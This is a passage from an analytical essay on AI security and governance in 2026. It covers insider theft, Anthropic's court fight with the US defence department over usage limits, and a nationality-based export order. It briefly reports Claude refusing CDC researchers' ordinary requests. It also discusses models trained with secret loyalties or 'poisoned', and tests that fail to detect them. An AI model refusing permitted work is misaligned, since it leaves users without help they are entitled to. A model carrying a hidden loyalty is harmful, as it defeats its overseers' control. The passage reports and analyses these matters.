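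The argument shows how such a coup could happen, but gives no good basis for estimating how likely one is. But its point about leaders doesn't depend on a coup. Vetting by the company can't control a chief executive, who can overrule the vetters, choose the security staff, decide who reads the logs and pick both people for a two-person check.

Davidson and colleagues want AI projects to enforce rules against misuse, audit their models for secret loyalties and share their most capable systems with several independent parties. Sharing the systems conflicts with RAND's advice to give fewer people access, because each additional person with access could steal the model. A company could reduce the conflict by letting outsiders use the model and inspect the training records while limiting access to the weights to a small group. Those outsiders would need the right to report to someone other than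 the chief executive.

### The costs of suspicion

Keeping Chinese staff away from sensitive work, as a company might consider doing after the Ding case, would mostly affect people who would not steal secrets. As an invented example, suppose that 600 of a company's 2,000 employees come from China and that each of them has a 0.1% chance of stealing secrets in a year, ten times the chance for any other employee. Replacing all 600 with people from elsewhere would reduce the expected number of thefts from about 0.74 a year to 0.2, but in a typical year at least 599 of those dismissed would have stolen nothing. The reduction depends entirely on the assumed tenfold difference, and a foreign service that could no longer recruit Chinese employees would offer money to others.

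Prosecution records are a poor measure of the real difference, because they depend on whom the authorities investigate. In 2018 the Department of Justice started the China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage. *MIT Technology Review* found in 2021 that nearly 90% of the defendants were of Chinese heritage and that only about a quarter had been convicted. The department ended the programme in 2022, partly because it had created a perception of bias. Yu Xie and colleagues (2023) surveyed about 1,300 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities, and 72% said they did not feel safe as researchers. The respondents volunteered, so frightened people may have been more likely to answer.

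Driving such people away would particularly harm AI companies, because a large share of the leading researchers in American AI studied in China. Controls on particular actions avoid driving them away, because a rule that no one acting alone can copy the weights applies equally to a Chinese engineer and to an Australian like Williams.

Fear of seeming prejudiced can also stop people from giving reasonable warnings. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher whom OpenAI dismissed in April 2024, said he had sent its board a memo criticising the company's security against theft by foreign states, and that the human resources department had told him his worry about Chinese espionage was racist. He said the company later dismissed him for sharing a document with outside researchers. OpenAI denied that his warnings had led to his dismissal.

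Monitoring also makes it riskier for staff to report wrongdoing. The records that show who copied a secret design also show who copied evidence of a safety failure, and a manager may have more reason to look for the second person. If a leader ordered staff to give a model a secret loyalty, the engineers who worked on it might be the only people able to notice. They are less likely to speak up if the company searches their files and treats every disclosure as theft.

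California's law protects employees who report catastrophic risks, but only if their job is to assess or manage such risks, so an engineer who came across something odd in the training code might not qualify. The law requires large developers to offer an anonymous internal channel for reports. It also protects reports to the state's attorney general and to federal authorities, which matters if the chief executive is under suspicion.

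## Governments as users and gatekeepers of AI models

An AI company can dismiss an employee or close a customer's account, but a government can be both its customer and its regulator. In early 2026 Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, had a dispute over who decides how the military may use Claude. In June the government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users' access to its newest models.

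### The demand for "all lawful uses"

Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, sets out the history of Anthropic's dispute with the military. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in March 2025 the defence department began using Claude Gov, a version for national security work. In this case the recipient also vetted the provider, spending 18 months on checks before it cleared Anthropic to support Top Secret projects. In July 2025 the department signed an agreement with the company worth up to $200 million.

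By January 2026, Anthropic's terms for the department were looser than its public ones. They allowed offensive hacking and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack people without a human making the decision.

In autumn 2025 the US defence department told Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered a similar clause to be added to all the department's AI contracts. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended one by arguing that existing law was not written for what AI can do with data about Americans, and the other by arguing that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare. He repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

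On 24 February Hegseth told Amodei that Anthropic's concerns were "understandable" but that other vendors had never raised them. He gave the company three days to accept. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, a label the government normally reserves for companies tied to foreign adversaries. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because together they imply that Claude is both too dangerous for the military to use and too important for it to do without.

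Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Taken literally, Hegseth's ban would have stopped a company that makes army boots from using Claude for its accounts. On 3 March the department formally excluded Anthropic under two laws, and soon gave its units 180 days to remove the company's products.

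Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, also wrote the department's four-page risk assessment, which called the company an "unacceptable national security threat". Two days later he emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

### Who should decide

Voters can remove a government but have no say in a company's usage policy. If a supplier may set limits beyond those in the law, its executives take over part of a decision that belongs to elected leaders. People who approve of Anthropic's two limits might feel differently about a supplier that refused to let its software help defend a particular ally.

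The government also argued, on practical grounds, that a commander needs to know before an operation whether a tool will work. Michael said that in December 2025 Anthropic had told the department it would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of the limits. He also thought the limits would spread through the department's contractors. Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes him asking on CNBC who is in the department's supply chain "besides weapons developers".

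The best reply is that declining to sell something doesn't overrule the buyer, since the government could still buy another model and Anthropic had offered to help it switch. A developer also knows a lot about how its own model fails, so a warning that Claude isn't ready to choose targets is partly a technical judgement.

Limiting a model to "lawful" use may also be a weak safeguard. American agencies have bought location data from brokers instead of getting a warrant. A model that could combine such records for millions of people would make the practice far more intrusive without any change in the law. Government lawyers often decide in secret what is lawful, so a bad decision may not reach a court for years. CyberPoint's staff spied on Emirati dissidents while the company held a valid American licence, which suggests that a job can be wrong even when it is officially approved.

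Seventeen former national security officials, including Avril Haines, a former director of national intelligence, told the appeal court that no company can keep a commitment to safety "if any safeguard DOD dislikes invites a supply-chain risk designation", according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*.

The government's and Anthropic's arguments conflict less than the rhetoric on both sides suggests. The government's argument is a good reason to stop buying Claude, but not to interfere with Anthropic's business. Lin accepted that the department could choose its own supplier. Anthropic's argument justifies turning down a contract, but it would be much weaker if the company withdrew a model in the middle of an operation. Nothing in Lin's account suggests that Anthropic had tried to do this.

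### Two laws and two rulings

Anthropic had to sue in two courts because the department had used two laws. In March, Lin suspended the measures challenged in her court, and on 27 August she ruled for the company. She found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it, without first giving the company a chance to respond. The law in her case covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system, and she saw no reason to think that Anthropic would.

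The Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit was more sympathetic to the government. In April it refused to suspend the ban under the other law. It did not want to manage military purchases during a war, and it described the harm to Anthropic as "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*. On 25 September it upheld the ban by two votes to one.

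The second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage "or otherwise manipulate" a product. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the majority counted training Claude to refuse certain tasks as manipulation, even if Anthropic meant well. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the judges as saying that the definition depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Judge Karen Henderson dissented, warning that the government could now apply the supply chain risk label to any contractor that enforced lawful restrictions the government disliked.

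According to the National Law Review, the ruling could apply to ordinary commercial features, such as a software company's ability to cut off a customer who doesn't pay. On that reading, almost any provider that keeps the power to revoke access is a supply chain risk to its customer.

The appeal court relied partly on evidence that Claude had been unhelpful before. *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), a summary by the law firm Steptoe, says that Claude had refused to answer researchers at one agency and that Anthropic had said a potential military operation would violate its terms. Lin describes what seem to be the same two episodes as much less serious. In Lin's account, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had been using the commercial version of Claude when it met the refusals, and Anthropic worked promptly to fix them.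 In the other episode, an Anthropic executive questioned Claude's use in an operation, and Amodei then confirmed that the company had no objection.

The courts also disagreed about why the government acted. Lin thought it wanted to make a public example of Anthropic. The D.C. Circuit's majority thought it acted because of the contract dispute, since the department had put up with years of public advocacy from the company. The refusal and Amodei's public statement came at almost the same time, so it is hard to separate their effects. But Hegseth's ban on unrelated business is fairly good evidence of punishment, because it would have done almost nothing to protect military software.

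On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the government opposed the request on 18 November. *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicts that the full court will rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the government in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are weak evidence for that forecast, however, and full courts seldom grant such requests.

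For now, the department can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' military work, but other federal agencies are allowed to use it. The ban has not crippled Anthropic, which went public in November, valued at almost $2 trillion. By then, Lin's early injunction had blocked the broadest measures. A smaller supplier might not have survived the month before the injunction.

### The terms OpenAI reports

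OpenAI says its own military contracts have similar limits. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the contracts rule out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions. As written, these limits are at least as strict as the ones Anthropic wanted.

If the department accepted those limits from OpenAI, its dispute with Anthropic may have been about something else, or OpenAI's contracts may give the department more say over what the words mean. Hegseth had ordered that every AI contract include an any-lawful-use clause, and a ban on "mass surveillance" restricts very little if the customer decides what counts as mass surveillance. Amodei seems to have believed something similar. In an internal memo that a news site published, he called the safeguards OpenAI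 and the department had agreed on "safety theater", though OpenAI was a rival that had just won business Anthropic was losing.

Other suppliers' terms are harder to compare because most military contracts are secret. Hegseth's remark that other vendors had never raised such concerns suggests that they accepted the department's clause more readily, but he was trying to pressure Anthropic when he said it.

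### Claude on classified networks

Anthropic was defending limits it had no technical means to enforce. Governments keep classified networks separate from the internet and don't want a company's staff to read their analysts' queries. Anthropic therefore supplies Claude to the department or its main contractor and has very little control afterwards.

| Power | Claude hosted by Anthropic | Claude on the department's systems |
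|---|---|---|
| Read requests | Yes, within the customer's privacy terms | No |
| Monitor automatically | Can flag misuse and sometimes block it | Records risk scores that Anthropic cannot see, and cannot block anything |
| Switch the model off | Yes | No |
| Change the model | Yes | Only by supplying a new one, which the department tests first |
| Enforce the terms of use | Can close the account | Has only the contract |

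Claude Gov may still refuse some requests because of how Anthropic trained it. But a refusal depends on how the model interprets the request, and Anthropic could not spot a surveillance project divided into steps that each look harmless.

Anthropic can also withhold its next model. The department's existing copy would still work as before, but it would fall behind newer models within months. This gives Anthropic some influence over a customer that wants the latest version, but not over one that has found another supplier.

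If the company has no other way to monitor end use, it has to ask questions, but Michael's risk assessment cited the executive's question about an operation as a sign of hostility. A supplier will hesitate to ask again if a question can count against it.

The government at first claimed Anthropic had more control than this. In March Michael told the court that the company might shut Claude off or alter it during a military operation. A week later he wrote only about the risk in new versions. Government lawyers later said real-time access was not the department's "true concern". They now feared that Anthropic would supply a deliberately "poisoned" model.

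That fear has some basis, because research has found that some tests of a model's answers don't detect secret loyalties. But the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other model whose workings outsiders can't inspect, so the argument is a reason to test every supplier's models more thoroughly.

Some reports claim that Anthropic's engineers helped the National Security Agency use Mythos. This would matter because an engineer working beside the analysts would see much more than the software reveals. Judge Lin's statement of the facts, in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, offers only indirect support. She cites news reports from about April 2026 that the agency had begun to deploy Mythos. She also says that Anthropic was in frequent contact with several agencies about how best to use the model, and had committed substantial resources at no cost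 to national security customers. She doesn't mention engineers at the agency, so the claim is plausible but unconfirmed. The deployment alone is awkward for the Department of Defense, because the agency is part of the department.

### The order of 12 June

On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US government ordered the company to stop foreign nationals from using them. The order applied even to Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic responded by switching off both models for everyone.

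The company probably had no quick way to do less. An ordinary account records an email address and a means of payment, but not the owner's citizenship. An internet address shows only roughly where someone is, so it can't identify a French engineer in Boston as French. Many people also use Claude through an employer whose staff come from dozens of countries. If Anthropic had tried to guess users' citizenship, each wrong guess would have broken the order.

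Some members of Project Glasswing kept the earlier model, Mythos Preview. *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 19 June that these included Cisco and Dragos, an American company that protects industrial systems. ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, lost its access, although nobody had accused it of misuse. Constantin observed that the export rule, rather than merit, determined who kept the model.

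The shutdown was temporary. AISI, a British government body, was testing Mythos 5 in July, so at least one foreign organisation could use it within weeks of the order. Anthropic loosened the biology safeguards on Fable 5 in August, so the public could probably use that model again by then.

The shutdown was fast because Anthropic could switch the models off on its own computers. By contrast, the department had allowed 180 days for removing Claude from military systems. But the shutdown also cut off Americans whom the order was not meant to affect.

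The harm to honest users is hard to measure, but figures from Anthropic's pilot programme give a rough idea of what defenders could lose. According to unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026), some of the participating organisations reported at least 129,000 verified software flaws between April and July, or about 1,000 a day. At that rate, cutting all these organisations off from the model for a week would have delayed the discovery of some 7,000 flaws, but several kept their access. The organisations counted the flaws themselves, and Anthropic has not published how many were serious or how many have been fixed.

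### Exports that never leave the country

If a company in California shows controlled technology to an Indian engineer in its own office, American export law treats this as a "deemed export" to India, and the company may need a licence. The rule generally exempts permanent residents and refugees. An order against all "foreign nationals" could be stricter, because permanent residents are still foreign nationals.

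Deemed export rules exist because people carry knowledge home. An export check at the airport could not have recovered what A. Q. Khan had learned at work in Amsterdam.

Rules based on nationality fit people who build AI models better than people who use them. An Anthropic engineer who works on the training code learns how to build a model and could take that knowledge abroad, while a customer only gets the model's answers. Some answers, such as a working exploit, are dangerous in themselves, but most are not, and a rule based on the user's nationality treats them all alike.

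Nationality is also a poor guide to intent, and a spy can fake it, as North Korean workers did with stolen American identities. A nationality rule most reliably excludes foreigners who are honest about their nationality. A strict rule might have stopped Peter Williams, an Australian in Washington who sold Trenchant's exploits, but it would also have excluded every honest Australian from a company whose customers include the Australian government.

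If developers recorded every user's citizenship, they could obey a similar order without shutting out Americans. But they would then hold identity documents for millions of people, which thieves would want. The government would also find it easier to issue such orders because fewer voters would notice.

Anthropic has since made Mythos available on a service that can meet nationality rules from the start. unwire.hk reported on 1 December that approved American public-sector security teams could use Mythos 5.2 through AWS GovCloud, an Amazon service for sensitive government work. The teams must pass Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program and meet extra conditions. They can use the model for work that falls under the US arms-export rules, which generally allow only American citizens, permanent residents and refugees to see controlled data without a licence.
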